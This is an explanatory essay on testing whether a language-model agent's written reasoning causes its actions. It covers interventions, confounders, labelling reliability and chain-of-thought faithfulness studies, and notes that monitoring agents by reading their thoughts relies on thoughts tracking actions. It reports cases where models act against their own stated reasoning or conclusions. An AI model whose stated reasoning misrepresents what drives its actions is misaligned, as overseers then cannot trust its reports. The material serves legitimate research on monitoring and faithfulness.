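# Labelling an AI agent's thoughts and showing that they cause its actions

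## What does it mean for a thought to cause an action?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as calling a software tool or sending a message, gets back a result, and takes another action. Online shops can use agents to handle returns and exchanges, and programmers use them to edit and test code. Many agents also write reasoning, which researchers call a thought, before each action. The agent doesn't send this thought to the user or the tools.

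Because an agent's thoughts are in ordinary language, they can read like reasons for its next action even if they didn't affect it. To interpret thousands of thoughts at once, researchers use a thought taxonomy, a set of categories into which a person or another model sorts the pieces of reasoning. This shows what agents write before they act, but not whether the writing influences what they do.

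In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a thought taxonomy for agents that deal with customers and other users. They concede in an appendix that this taxonomy of thoughts does "not directly measure their causal impact on subsequent actions". To study that impact, they measure the length of the agents' messages, sort the statements in those messages with an action taxonomy, and present case studies of single episodes. All three analyses compare agents that think with agents that do not. None of them changes one thought while keeping the rest of the situation the same, so they cannot isolate the effect of a particular thought, or kind of thought, on the next action.

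Whether a thought causes an action or merely accompanies it matters in practice. A developer who traces a bad action to a line of reasoning and works to remove it has wasted the effort if the agent would have acted the same way anyway. Someone who monitors agents by reading their thoughts can use thoughts that merely accompany actions, but only while the two continue to occur together, and a causal link is a reason to expect that they will.

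### One turn of the loop

Take a fictional case. A customer has ordered a blue kettle and a toaster, and she asks the shop's agent to swap the blue kettle for a red one. The shop allows only one change per order. A turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. The model starts from a context, *o*, which is everything in its prompt: the shop's rules, the customer's message and the order record that the agent has looked up.
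2. From the context the model samples a thought, *t*. Sampling means that the model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) and draws one, over and over, so the same context can yield different thoughts. Suppose it writes: "The rules allow one change per order. I should warn her first."
3. From the context and the thought together the model samples an action, *a*. Here it is a message that mentions the limit and asks whether she wants to change anything else.
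4. The customer replies, and her reply enters the next context. If the action had been a tool call, the tool's output would have gone there instead.

The full record of these turns is called a trajectory. In symbols, the model draws *t* from P(*t* | *o*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *o*, *t*), where the bar means "given".

The model produces thoughts and actions in the same way. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) notes that both consist of tokens from one vocabulary, and that a parser, a piece of software outside the model, separates them. Text counts as a thought when the parser does not pass it on. The thought about the one-change rule can therefore affect the kettle order only by shifting the probabilities of the agent's possible actions.

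### Setting a thought instead of observing it

A researcher might collect a thousand such episodes from many shops and find that agents that wrote about the one-change rule nearly always warned the customer, while agents that did not write about it rarely did. This pattern would not show that the thought causes the warning, because some of the shops might have put an instruction in the prompt to mention the limit. That instruction would make the model both write about the rule and send the warning, whether or not the thought contributed anything. The instruction is a confounder, which is something that influences both the thought and the action and so makes them occur together.

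The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the standard example of this problem, a barometer. Atmospheric pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the two are correlated, but turning the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Turning it by hand is an intervention, in which the experimenter sets one variable to a chosen value, cutting it off from its usual causes, and leaves everything else to run as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(*X* = *x*), to distinguish it from observing that *X* has the value *x*.

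With a language model the corresponding experiment is easy to describe. The researcher stops the model before it writes its thought, puts a chosen text in that place, and lets the model continue to the action. Let *t* be the thought about the one-change rule and let *t*′ be "The red kettle is in stock, so I will make the swap." The causal effect on the action *a*, the warning, is

P(*a* | do(*t*), *o*) − P(*a* | do(*t*′), *o*)

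The effect is the probability that the agent sends the warning when the researcher makes the thought read *t*, minus the probability that it does so in the same context when the researcher makes the thought read *t*′. If the agent warns the customer in 80 of 100 runs with the first thought and in 30 of 100 with the second, the estimated effect is 0.5. If the counts are 80 and 79, the estimated effect is 0.01, so however sensible the first thought looked, switching to it from the second made almost no difference.

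The formula compares two thoughts, so it defines a thought's effect only relative to an alternative. The effect is also specific to one context. If the prompt repeated the one-change rule five times, for example, switching between the same two thoughts might make no difference to the action.

Language models are easier to study than the weather because a researcher can completely fix the context, which is by definition all that the model has when it starts a thought. Nothing can then influence both the whole thought and the action, since the random draws for one are independent of the draws for the other. So for a complete thought in a fixed context, observing the thought and setting it give the same probabilities for the action. This helps less in practice than one would hope, because a long thought almost never recurs word for word, and a study that pools labelled thoughts from many contexts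 has not fixed the context. For a single sentence, observing and setting can differ even within one thought, because the sentences before it influence both that sentence and the action.

The thought can also be a mediator, something through which one thing affects another. Suppose the researcher deletes the one-change rule from the shop's prompt and the warnings stop. The rule evidently influenced the action. It may have done so through the thought, but it may also have done so directly, because the model still has the rule in its input when it writes the message. To test the route through the thought, the researcher deletes the rule and pastes in the old thought about it. If the warnings return, the thought can carry the rule's influence. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this scheme to question answering and splits the total effect of a changed problem into a direct part and an indirect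 part that runs through the reasoning.

Here too, holding a mediator fixed has to mean intervening to set its value. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, warns that this differs from selecting cases in which the mediator happens to have the same value, and that confusing the two can reverse the conclusion. Mediators can also come after the action. If thinking makes the agent's messages shorter, and short messages leave out the warning, then message length carries part of the effect of thinking on whether the customer gets the order she wanted.

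### Four claims that sound alike

"The agent's reasoning caused what it did" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

It can mean that *thinking at all changes actions*. To show this, a researcher runs the same agent on the same tasks with thinking switched on and then off. The main experiments of Li and colleagues have this form, so they describe thinking as an intervention on the distribution from which the agent draws its action. But switching thinking on also gives the model extra computation from the tokens it writes, and usually a different prompt that includes an instruction to think. The kettle agent might therefore warn fewer customers with thinking on even if none of its thoughts were about warnings.

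*The content of the thinking changes actions* is a stronger statement. To test it, the researcher has the agent write or receive a thought in every run and varies the thought's content while keeping the context, the format and preferably the length the same. A common control replaces the reasoning with an equally long row of dots. If the agent performs as well with the dots, the content of the reasoning was not responsible for its performance. Content can affect actions even when the on–off comparison shows no difference. If half of the kettle agent's thoughts make a warning more likely and half make it less likely, the effects can cancel out, and the agent warns equally often with and without thinking.

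After sorting an agent's thoughts into kinds, a researcher may want to claim that *a given kind of thought changes actions*, for example that planning a message to the user makes the agent more forthcoming. How often a kind occurs is no evidence either way, since one that fills half of all reasoning might have no effect and a rare one might determine most outcomes. Evidence would come from comparing, in each of many contexts, thoughts that contain the kind with thoughts that lack it but are otherwise alike. This is hard to arrange because a researcher can insert only a particular text into a prompt, not a category, and a text that mentions the shop's rules will tend to differ from one that doesn't in length, tone and the plan it ends on.

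Finally, when people read a log, the claim they usually have in mind is that *this thought caused this action*. Resampling the action many times under each thought gives the action's probability under each, but doesn't show whether the thought caused the action in a single case. In the earlier example, warnings appeared in 80 of 100 runs with one thought and 30 of 100 with the other. If each of the first hundred runs were replayed with the other thought and the same random draws, these totals imply that between 10 and 30 of the 80 warnings would still have appeared. So between 50 and 70 of them depended on the thought, but a developer can't tell from the totals whether the warning in front of her is one of those.

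Even a perfect replay would leave a puzzle about what philosophers call actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard case. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. Suzy's throw broke the window, even though it would have broken without her. The same can happen with an agent. Without the thought about the one-change rule, the model might have picked up the rule from the prompt while composing its message. Deleting the thought would then leave the warning in place, even if the thought produced it in the original run. Several formal definitions handle cases like this one, but according to the entry, none of them matches intuition in every case.

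### The thought is in the input, but the model may not use it

The thought is in the model's input when the model picks its action, but that alone doesn't show that the thought influences the choice.

A thought that a model receives as input can affect its action, but it may not, because a function need not depend on all its inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a gas grill: one could add "0 × meat cooked" to the equation for the gas level, and the meat would appear in the equation without affecting the gas. A model can likewise take in a thought and produce nearly the same action probabilities regardless of the thought's content. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) therefore treats the role of reasoning as an empirical question for each agent and task. The reasoning may carry out a computation that the action depends on, record information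 for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it.

There is some reason to take the last possibility seriously. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a classifier can often predict from a model's internal activations whether it will call a tool, before the model has written any reasoning. This means that a thought and an action can agree because both follow from something earlier, although an early leaning might still lead to the action through the thought.

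*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that agreement between a thought and an action proves little about whether the thought caused the action. Twelve models wrote an intermediate structure before making a decision, on tasks where the structure fully determines the correct decision. In one task, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer and then gives a score, which should be the weighted sum of the rubric entries. The researchers edited the structure, for instance by flipping entries, and checked whether the decision changed to match. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their own structures in about 72% of cases on average, but they agreed both before and after the edit in only about 49%. The gap was similar on two of the other three tasks and smaller on the remaining one.

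These were not agents, and the checklists are tidier than free reasoning. Some of the failures were calculation errors, because the gap largely disappeared when an outside tool worked out the decision from the structure. Still, a doctor or teacher who corrected such a checklist would often find that the verdict did not change to match.

Experiments that change a single reasoning step need more careful interpretation. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaces step *k* with a contradictory one, written do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), and has the model rewrite the later steps. Khanzadeh reports that answers to factual questions mostly stayed the same and takes this as proof that the reasoning did not affect the answers. The numbers are doubtful, since the paper describes 500 queries in one place and an audit of 30 reasoning traces in another. Even if they are right, the inference is weak because, as the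 paper notes, the agent often spots the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original answer. Such an agent may well be relying on the reasoning that came after the edit.

Other experiments have found that an agent's written reasoning strongly influences its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing the reasoning text in a small grid world strongly shifted which action the agent preferred. In a task about locked files, Mouseli and Moayedi gave two small models reasoning written for a history slightly different from their own. When the fact that differed had stayed the same since the start of the episode, both models tended to act on the substituted reasoning, even where their own history contradicted it. When that fact had changed during the episode, one model still tended to act on the substituted reasoning, while the other hardly responded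 to it.

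## How are thoughts labelled, and how reliable are the labels?

To test whether a kind of thought influences an agent's actions, a researcher first has to identify the thoughts of that kind. A person or a model divides the agent's reasoning into pieces and assigns each piece to a category. Either step can introduce errors, which carry over into any comparison between thoughts and actions.

### Planning and perception

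Li and colleagues split each thought into atomic statements, pieces that each make a single point, and classify every statement in two steps. They first separate planning, in which the agent works out what to do, from perception, in which it takes stock of the situation. They then separate statements that concern the user from statements that concern the environment, such as the shop's database and tools. They illustrate the procedure with a thought of four statements. The fictional kettle agent could write one too:

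| Statement | Planning or perception | User or environment |
|---|---|---|
| "She wants a red kettle instead of the blue one." | Perception | User |
| "The order is still pending." | Perception | Environment |
| "I should tell her she can change the order only once." | Planning | User |
| "Then I will call the exchange tool." | Planning | Environment |

Half of the statements in this thought are planning, but that share depends on how the thought is split into statements. If the agent had written its two plans as one sentence and the labeller hadn't split it, planning would be one statement in three. If the labeller had counted the one-change rule as a separate statement, planning would be two in five.

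Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 label the thoughts in 20% of the trajectories. In the GPT-series models, more than half of the thoughts were planning. In GPT-5, tool-calling thoughts rose from 44.4% to 59.5% when the researchers changed the format it had to think in.

These figures are shares, so they can rise even if GPT-5 didn't plan more tool calls. The share would rise by the same amount if GPT-5 wrote as many tool-calling statements as before and about 46% fewer other statements.

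No published check measures how accurate the thought labels are. The human check in the appendix covers the agents' messages to users, which have a separate taxonomy, and it compares totals. Totals can match even when the labels disagree. For example, two labellers could each mark 50 of 100 statements as planning without choosing any of the same statements.

GPT-4.1 and the human labeller differ even on the totals. Between the two conditions that the check compares, GPT-4.1's total fell from 47.8 to 32.5 and the human's fell from 47.1 to 37.8, so GPT-4.1's drop was about 65% larger. If GPT-4.1 made similar errors on thoughts, those errors could account for part of the rise in tool-calling thoughts.

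*Thinking Is Not Telling*, a later version of the study, uses a stricter procedure to label messages. GPT-4.1 may mark a category as present only if it quotes an exact span of the message as evidence, and it isn't shown the agent's thoughts or tool calls. Li and colleagues also measured how consistently GPT-4.1 repeats its own labels, but consistency doesn't show that the labels are correct, because GPT-4.1 could make the same mistake each time.

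### Relations between thoughts, actions and results

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, labelled how the parts of a trajectory relate to each other. They sampled 40 trajectories from each of three agents that repair software, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. The 120 trajectories contain 2,822 turns, from which the researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs by hand. They started without fixed categories and developed them as they read:

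- A thought and the action in the same turn show *alignment* or *misalignment*.
- A thought can be a *follow-up*, *refinement*, *redundancy*, *divergence* or *contradiction* of the thought before it.
- An action can be a *follow-up*, *refinement*, *repetition* or *divergence* from the action before it.
- The next thought can *follow up* on a result, *refine* an idea with it or *misinterpret* it, or the result can have *no influence* on the thought.
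- For the next action, a result can be *informative* or *triggering*, or have *no influence*.

Actions matched the preceding thought in 98.6% of cases for RepairAgent, 96.8% for OpenHands and 96.3% for AutoCodeRover. Between 70% and 80% of thoughts were follow-ups to the previous one. Several labels that suggest trouble were more common when the agent failed its task, as these percentages show:

| Label | RepairAgent, success / failure | OpenHands, success / failure | AutoCodeRover, success / failure |
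|---|---|---|---|
| Thought–action misalignment | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 4.8 |
| Redundant thought | 5.2 / 9.8 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| Repeated action | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| Result has no influence on next action | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |

Bouzenia and Pradel use causal language when they interpret the misalignments. They write that a single one "can cause failure or increase computational cost", and recommend that developers build in checks for them. But they say in their limitations section that their analyses show associations "without establishing causality between behaviors and task success". Their main example is one run in which RepairAgent set out to refine a plausible fix, submitted an empty one, and continued until turn 38.

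The association between misalignment and failure is weaker than it looks. Only 1 of 10 successful RepairAgent trajectories contained a misalignment, against 12 of 30 failed ones, but the failed trajectories averaged 40 turns and the successful ones 22, so the failed ones had more chances to include one. If every turn carried the same 1.4% risk, about 43% of 40-turn trajectories and 27% of 22-turn trajectories would contain at least one misalignment. A set of ten successful trajectories would then include no more than one with a misalignment about a fifth of the time.

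Some of the labels are causal claims. To mark a result as having "no influence" on the next action, or as "triggering" it, an annotator has to judge what the agent would have done with a different result, and the log doesn't contain that. The labels also rest on the judgement of the researchers, some of whom labelled the pairs and discussed the doubtful ones with the others. The paper mentions checking agreement between annotators but gives no figure.

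### The poker study

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on how the researcher extracts a label. Language-model agents played Texas Hold'em poker against each other in a simulator. Wang split the path from reasoning to action into two steps, and checked whether the agent's stated conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that conclusion.

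To check whether agents' actions matched their conclusions, Wang compared two ways of reading the conclusion. A free-text parser searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The action contradicted the parsed conclusion in 26.4% of the decisions that the parser could read for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also had the agents write their decision on a separate line with an explicit tag. With the tag, the disagreement fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite, and was 1.4% for a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner.

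Most of the apparent disagreement came from the free-text parser. An agent that weighs its options mentions several actions, and the last one it mentions may not be the one it chooses. The parser also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, which left the parser almost no text to work with. The model also wrote a readable tag in only 62% of its responses.

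The comparison is less reliable for Haiku than for Flash-Lite. Haiku's 0.7% probably comes from a larger run in which the agents had to write in a stricter format, and the format may account for some of the drop. The figure's confidence interval, 0.4% to 1.2%, is too narrow for the 387 decisions that Haiku's step-by-step player made in the main experiment.

Near-perfect agreement between conclusion and action doesn't show that the conclusion caused the action. The tagged line comes just before the action, so the model may have chosen a move earlier and then stated it in both places. Testing for causation requires editing the tagged line and checking whether the action changes to match. When Somov and colleagues made this kind of edit to checklists, what the model did next often no longer matched the checklist.

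Wang studied the step from reasoning to conclusion by having the agents write four labelled lines. One gave the agent's equity, roughly its chance of winning the hand, and another gave the pot odds, the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. A third stated a rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. The fourth gave the decision. A simulation estimated the true equity for each hand and supplied a reference action.

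Haiku played 150 hands this way and produced 1,928 complete responses. Its action matched the reference in 62.1% of them. Wang could sort 653 of the 731 mismatches:

- In 37.8%, the agent had misjudged its equity by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, its inputs were plausible, but its decision contradicted the rule it had just written.
- The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases.

In one contradiction, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but the agent called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 218 contradictions, 99.5% were cautious in this way. If Haiku were simply bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted the rule in only 8.4% of its 466 sortable errors and misjudged its equity in 51.5%.

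Wang goes a little too far in describing the contradictions as failures of the agent to follow its own reasoning, and as independent of whether the reference policy is right. The prompt specified the rule's exact wording, so the agent may have copied it without reasoning from it. And the 218 contradictions all come from decisions already marked wrong for not matching the reference policy, so they exclude any decision that broke the rule but matched the reference.

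Wang then tested whether an instruction could reduce the contradictions. Two of the four Haiku players at a table received only the usual prompt. Wang also told the other two to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it. With this instruction, contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions over 150 hands, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

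The instruction clearly changed what the agents did, but it might have made them raise more often in general without making them rely more on their written numbers. That would probably have led to more reckless errors, yet 96.4% of the remaining contradictions were still cautious, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Wang changed the prompt and let the agents write their own thoughts, so the test can't separate the instruction's effect through the reasoning from its direct effect on the action.

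Stating a rule in the prompt was not enough by itself. In the main experiment, some players received a simpler version of the rule and had to answer without written reasoning. They did not consistently do better than the other players, and for Flash-Lite they had the lowest agreement with the reference, 49.3%.

### How often labellers agree

The poker tags are easy to check because a move is either a raise or it isn't. Categories such as "planning" leave more room for judgement, so researchers usually have two labellers work independently and compare the results. Some of their agreement will be luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

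κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two labellers each label half of the statements as planning, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5.

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), two people labelled 425 reasoning traces and agreed with a kappa of about 0.71. *STOP* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash and human annotators agreed on 88.9% of 463 reasoning segments. Most of the disagreements came from a simple rule for splitting the text. A segment might explore an idea and also draw an interim conclusion, and the model and the human would label it by different parts. Neither label was plainly wrong, which suggests that some disagreement would persist with a better labeller.

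Agreement also depends on how clearly researchers define the categories. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used language models to grade a taxonomy of reasoning on qualities such as completeness. Their grades agreed only moderately with human grades (kappa or correlation of 0.45 to 0.52), but kappa reached 0.80 for well-defined categories. When a person named 15 of the categories without seeing the model's names, eight names matched exactly, six partly, and one not at all.

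*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes the kind of check that Li and colleagues' thought labels lack. Three annotators from a pool of seven independently labelled each sampled piece of reasoning, and could answer that they couldn't determine its type. The researchers compared GPT-5's label for each piece with the majority label, and counted pieces without a majority as mismatches.

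Automatic labellers can give very different results because they apply different standards. In one kind of faithfulness test, researchers add a hint to a question, keep the cases in which the hint influenced the model's answer, and label the reasoning faithful if it acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. One that searched for fixed phrases labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful, one that added language-model judges to that search labelled 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet, as a separate judge, labelled 69.7% faithful.

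Sonnet's standard was stricter and required the hint to be "load-bearing" in the reasoning, which is again a causal claim that a labeller makes by reading. *Lie to Me* (2026) used agreement between two such classifiers as its test of validity, since labelling more than 3,000 cases by hand would have cost too much. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to flatter the user, the classifiers' rates differed by 43.4 percentage points. With a gap that large, neither rate is very informative until someone defines what the label should record.

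### What labelling errors do to an association

The effect of labelling errors on a result depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 thoughts from kettle agents, and half of them mention the one-change rule. The agent warns the customer after 80% of the thoughts that mention the rule and after 30% of the others, a difference of 50 points. Now suppose the labeller gets a random 20% of each group wrong. The thoughts labelled as mentioning the rule then include 400 that do and 100 that don't, and warnings follow 70% of them. Warnings follow 40% of the rest. The measured difference is now only 30 points, and a weaker association might become too small to detect.

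Systematic labelling errors can create an association where none exists. Suppose instead that warnings follow exactly half of the thoughts in each group. The labeller can see the agent's message, and when it contains a warning, the labeller tends to read the rule into a vague thought. Say the labeller wrongly marks 75 of the 250 thoughts that lack the rule but precede a warning as mentioning it, and labels every other thought correctly. Warnings now appear to follow 57% of the thoughts labelled as mentioning the rule and 41% of the others. The labelling errors create this entire 15-point difference, even though 92.5% of the labels are correct, compared with 80% in the first example. This is a good reason to hide the action from whoever labels the thought.

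In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models, and used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on the original reference labels, and with small models about half did. The errors hid real effects more often than they produced false ones, and some reversed the direction of an effect or exaggerated its size.

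More accurate models produced fewer wrong results, but accuracy explained little of the variation in the risk of error. Results near the threshold of statistical significance were wrong most often, with error rates approaching 70%. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. These rates come from tasks such as classifying political texts and may not apply to agents' thoughts, but labelling errors distort results in the same ways.

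Statisticians have developed corrections that combine many machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) describes two of the main ones, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Both compare the labels on items that have both kinds and use the difference to adjust the overall estimate. For a simple share, the adjustment amounts to

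corrected share = machine share in all items + (human share − machine share) in the checked items

Suppose people relabelled 200 random statements from each of GPT-5's two thinking formats. If GPT-4.1's labels gave the right share of tool-calling thoughts on average in the first format but overcounted them by 6 points in the second, the reported rise of 15.1 points would shrink to 9.1. If the human labels differed from GPT-4.1's on 12% of the statements in the second format, the 6-point correction would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way.

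The same trade-off appears in the tests by Baumann and colleagues. The corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and machine labels. Researchers can get more from the machine labels by keeping the model's probability for each category instead of only its top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this can affect the efficiency of the corrected estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several software packages, including one that can correct errors in a label used as either the predictor or the outcome.

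All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Where people can't agree on whether a sentence is planning or perception, a researcher has to define the categories more precisely before using human labels to make corrections.

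## Why does a label that predicts an action not show a cause?

Even if every label is correct, a confounder can make a kind of thought and an action occur together. Whether this happens depends on which runs a researcher compares. In one kind of comparison, the association equals the causal effect.

### Complete thoughts in one context

Suppose the same model is run many times from one context *o*, and the complete thought is recorded each time. The runs differ only because the model draws its tokens at random. Let *U* be the random draws used to sample the thought, and *V* those used to sample the action. The model writes the thought *T* = *f*(*o*, *U*) and then takes the action *A* = *g*(*o*, *T*, *V*), where *f* and *g* stand for the model with its sampling settings.

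1. If the researcher pastes in the thought *t*, the action is *g*(*o*, *t*, *V*). So P(*a* | do(*t*), *o*) is the probability that *g*(*o*, *t*, *V*) = *a*.
2. If she waits for the model to write *t* by itself, she keeps only the runs in which *f*(*o*, *U*) = *t*. The action in those runs is also *g*(*o*, *t*, *V*). So P(*a* | *t*, *o*) is the probability that *g*(*o*, *t*, *V*) = *a*, given that *f*(*o*, *U*) = *t*.
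3. The condition *f*(*o*, *U*) = *t* concerns only *U*. Because *U* and *V* are independent, it carries no information about *V*, and dropping it changes nothing.

Therefore

P(*a* | do(*t*), *o*) = P(*a* | *t*, *o*)

The random draws do the same job here as the coin flip that assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

The proof requires *o* to be everything in the model's input. A log that leaves out a hidden system prompt, or earlier thoughts that are still in the prompt, makes different inputs look the same. It also requires *t* to be the complete thought, but some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Two thoughts with the same summary can differ in a sentence that the summary omits, and that sentence may affect both the rest of the thought and the action.

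The researcher also has to keep every run, because selecting runs can itself create an association between thoughts and actions. This can happen if a system generates several thoughts with their actions and passes on only the pair with the best action, or if the researcher sees only the runs that led to complaints.

Someone who runs an open model on her own computer can meet all of these conditions. Studies that pool labelled thoughts usually don't.

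### Pooling easy and hard cases

Suppose an agent handles 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones. The label is "plans a tool call", and the action is making an exchange without asking the customer anything. The label appears in 80 of the easy cases and 20 of the hard ones. The agent makes the exchange at once in 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, whatever it wrote beforehand:

| Requests | Action follows, with the label | Action follows, without the label |
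|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The pooled rates differ by 48 points, although the label has no effect at all. Difficulty is the confounder.

The usual remedy is to compare cases of equal difficulty and average the differences, which here gives the right answer, zero. But it works only as well as the researcher can measure difficulty. If she misclassifies a random 20% of the easy cases as hard and 20% of the hard cases as easy, a difference of about 35 points remains within each of her groups.

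This kind of mistake is easy to make. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 19 coding agents on the same 500 software repairs. Twelve of the repairs needed at most ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour, but no agent completed any of them.

Both parts of the invented pattern also occur in real reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the mental processes in models' solutions to mathematics problems and found that generating hypotheses and organising information both became more common as the problems got harder. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length of reasoning. Length mattered mainly on questions the model could sometimes solve. If the easy and the hardest questions were pooled,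 hypothesis generation would predict failure, as would anything else typical of hard problems.

Difficulty isn't the only possible confounder. The early leaning towards a tool call that *Therefore I am. I Think* reports could be another.

For coding agents, the choice of comparison can even reverse an association. Earlier studies reported that failed trajectories tend to be longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successes and failures on the same task, using 9,374 trajectories, and found that failed trajectories tended to be shorter. They argue that studies without this control, including Bouzenia and Pradel's, did not separate the agents' behaviour from the difficulty of the tasks.

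The reversed relation isn't good evidence of a cause either. The data contain about one run per agent and task, so comparing runs within a task means comparing different agents, and a stronger model might both work for longer and succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this, but their title still uses the phrase "behavioral drivers" of success, which covers behaviours such as gathering context before editing. They also find that the underlying language model is the main influence on both behaviour and outcome, which makes it a confounder for these associations. In their opening example, Claude 4 Sonnet fixed a bug with one edit and GPT-4 failed after 28 syntax errors, so the agents differed in their underlying model as well as in how they worked.

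Sampling many reasoning traces for the same question avoids most of these problems. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question with each of ten models. They subtracted the question's average length and correctness from each trace's values and measured the association that remained. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct. Traces with less review (text that checks or restates earlier steps) were also more often correct for most models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite on mathematics.

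Pooling responses across problems doesn't always mislead. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate both within single problems and across the whole dataset. But the comparison within problems was needed to show that the pooled result did not merely reflect differences in difficulty.

Even a perfect adjustment gives an average effect, and the effect may differ widely between contexts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered models' written reasoning and found that the models still reached the right answer on easy tasks but followed the altered text on hard ones. An average from a benchmark of mostly easy tasks would be a poor guide to the effect on hard tasks, where the reasoning matters most.

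### Other content in the same thought

The comparison by Feng and colleagues nearly holds the context fixed, but it doesn't show that shortening a trace would make its answer more accurate. Traces of different lengths also differ in what they contain, and that difference could explain the accuracy.

The same problem arises with the kettle agent. A researcher samples 100 thoughts from one context, and half of them mention the one-change rule. Of these 50, 40 end with "So I will warn her first" and 10 with "So I will make the swap." Among the 50 thoughts that don't mention the rule, the numbers are reversed. The agent usually acts in line with the closing sentence. It sends a warning after 90% of the thoughts that end with a plan to warn and after 10% of those that end with a plan to make the swap.

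Warnings then follow 37 of the 50 thoughts that mention the rule (36 + 1, or 74%) and 13 of the 50 that don't (9 + 4, or 26%). These figures match those in the pooled example, even though the context never changed. The closing sentence here plays the role that difficulty played there.

Whether mentioning the rule affected the action depends on why the model wrote each closing sentence. The mention may have led the model to decide on a warning, and so influenced the action. Or an earlier sentence, such as "She seems unsure about this order", may have led the model both to mention the rule and to decide on a warning, in which case it would have warned her just as often without the mention. The counts are the same in both cases. Comparing only thoughts with the same closing sentence doesn't separate the two, because in both cases the model then warns her equally often with and without the mention.

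Political scientists face the same problem when they study how texts persuade people. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer call a feature such as "attacks an opponent" a latent treatment, because a researcher can change it only by changing the text. If she assigns advertisements to readers at random, she can estimate the effect of each advertisement. To estimate the effect of attacking by comparing readers of advertisements that attack with readers of those that don't, she must also assume either that the advertisements' other features are independent of whether they attack, or that those features don't influence the response.

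Fong and Grimmer illustrate this with invented numbers. Attacking lowers turnout by 5 points in one type of advertisement and by 11 points in another. The types are equally common, so the average effect is a fall of 8 points. But 75% of the attack advertisements and only 33% of the others belong to the type with lower turnout. Comparing turnout between attack advertisements and the others therefore gives a fall of 10.7 points, even though readers were assigned to advertisements at random. About two thirds of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed from two leading journals were open to this kind of error.

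The other content in a text can matter more than the label. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two biographies that both state that a candidate served in the military, while one adds that he was "dishonorably discharged". Agents' thoughts combine content in the same way. In the thought that Li and colleagues use to illustrate their taxonomy, the agent notes that the user wants to exchange an item, and two sentences later says it will look up the user's details. If the agent then looks them up, both the label for the user's intention and the agent's stated plan predict the action.

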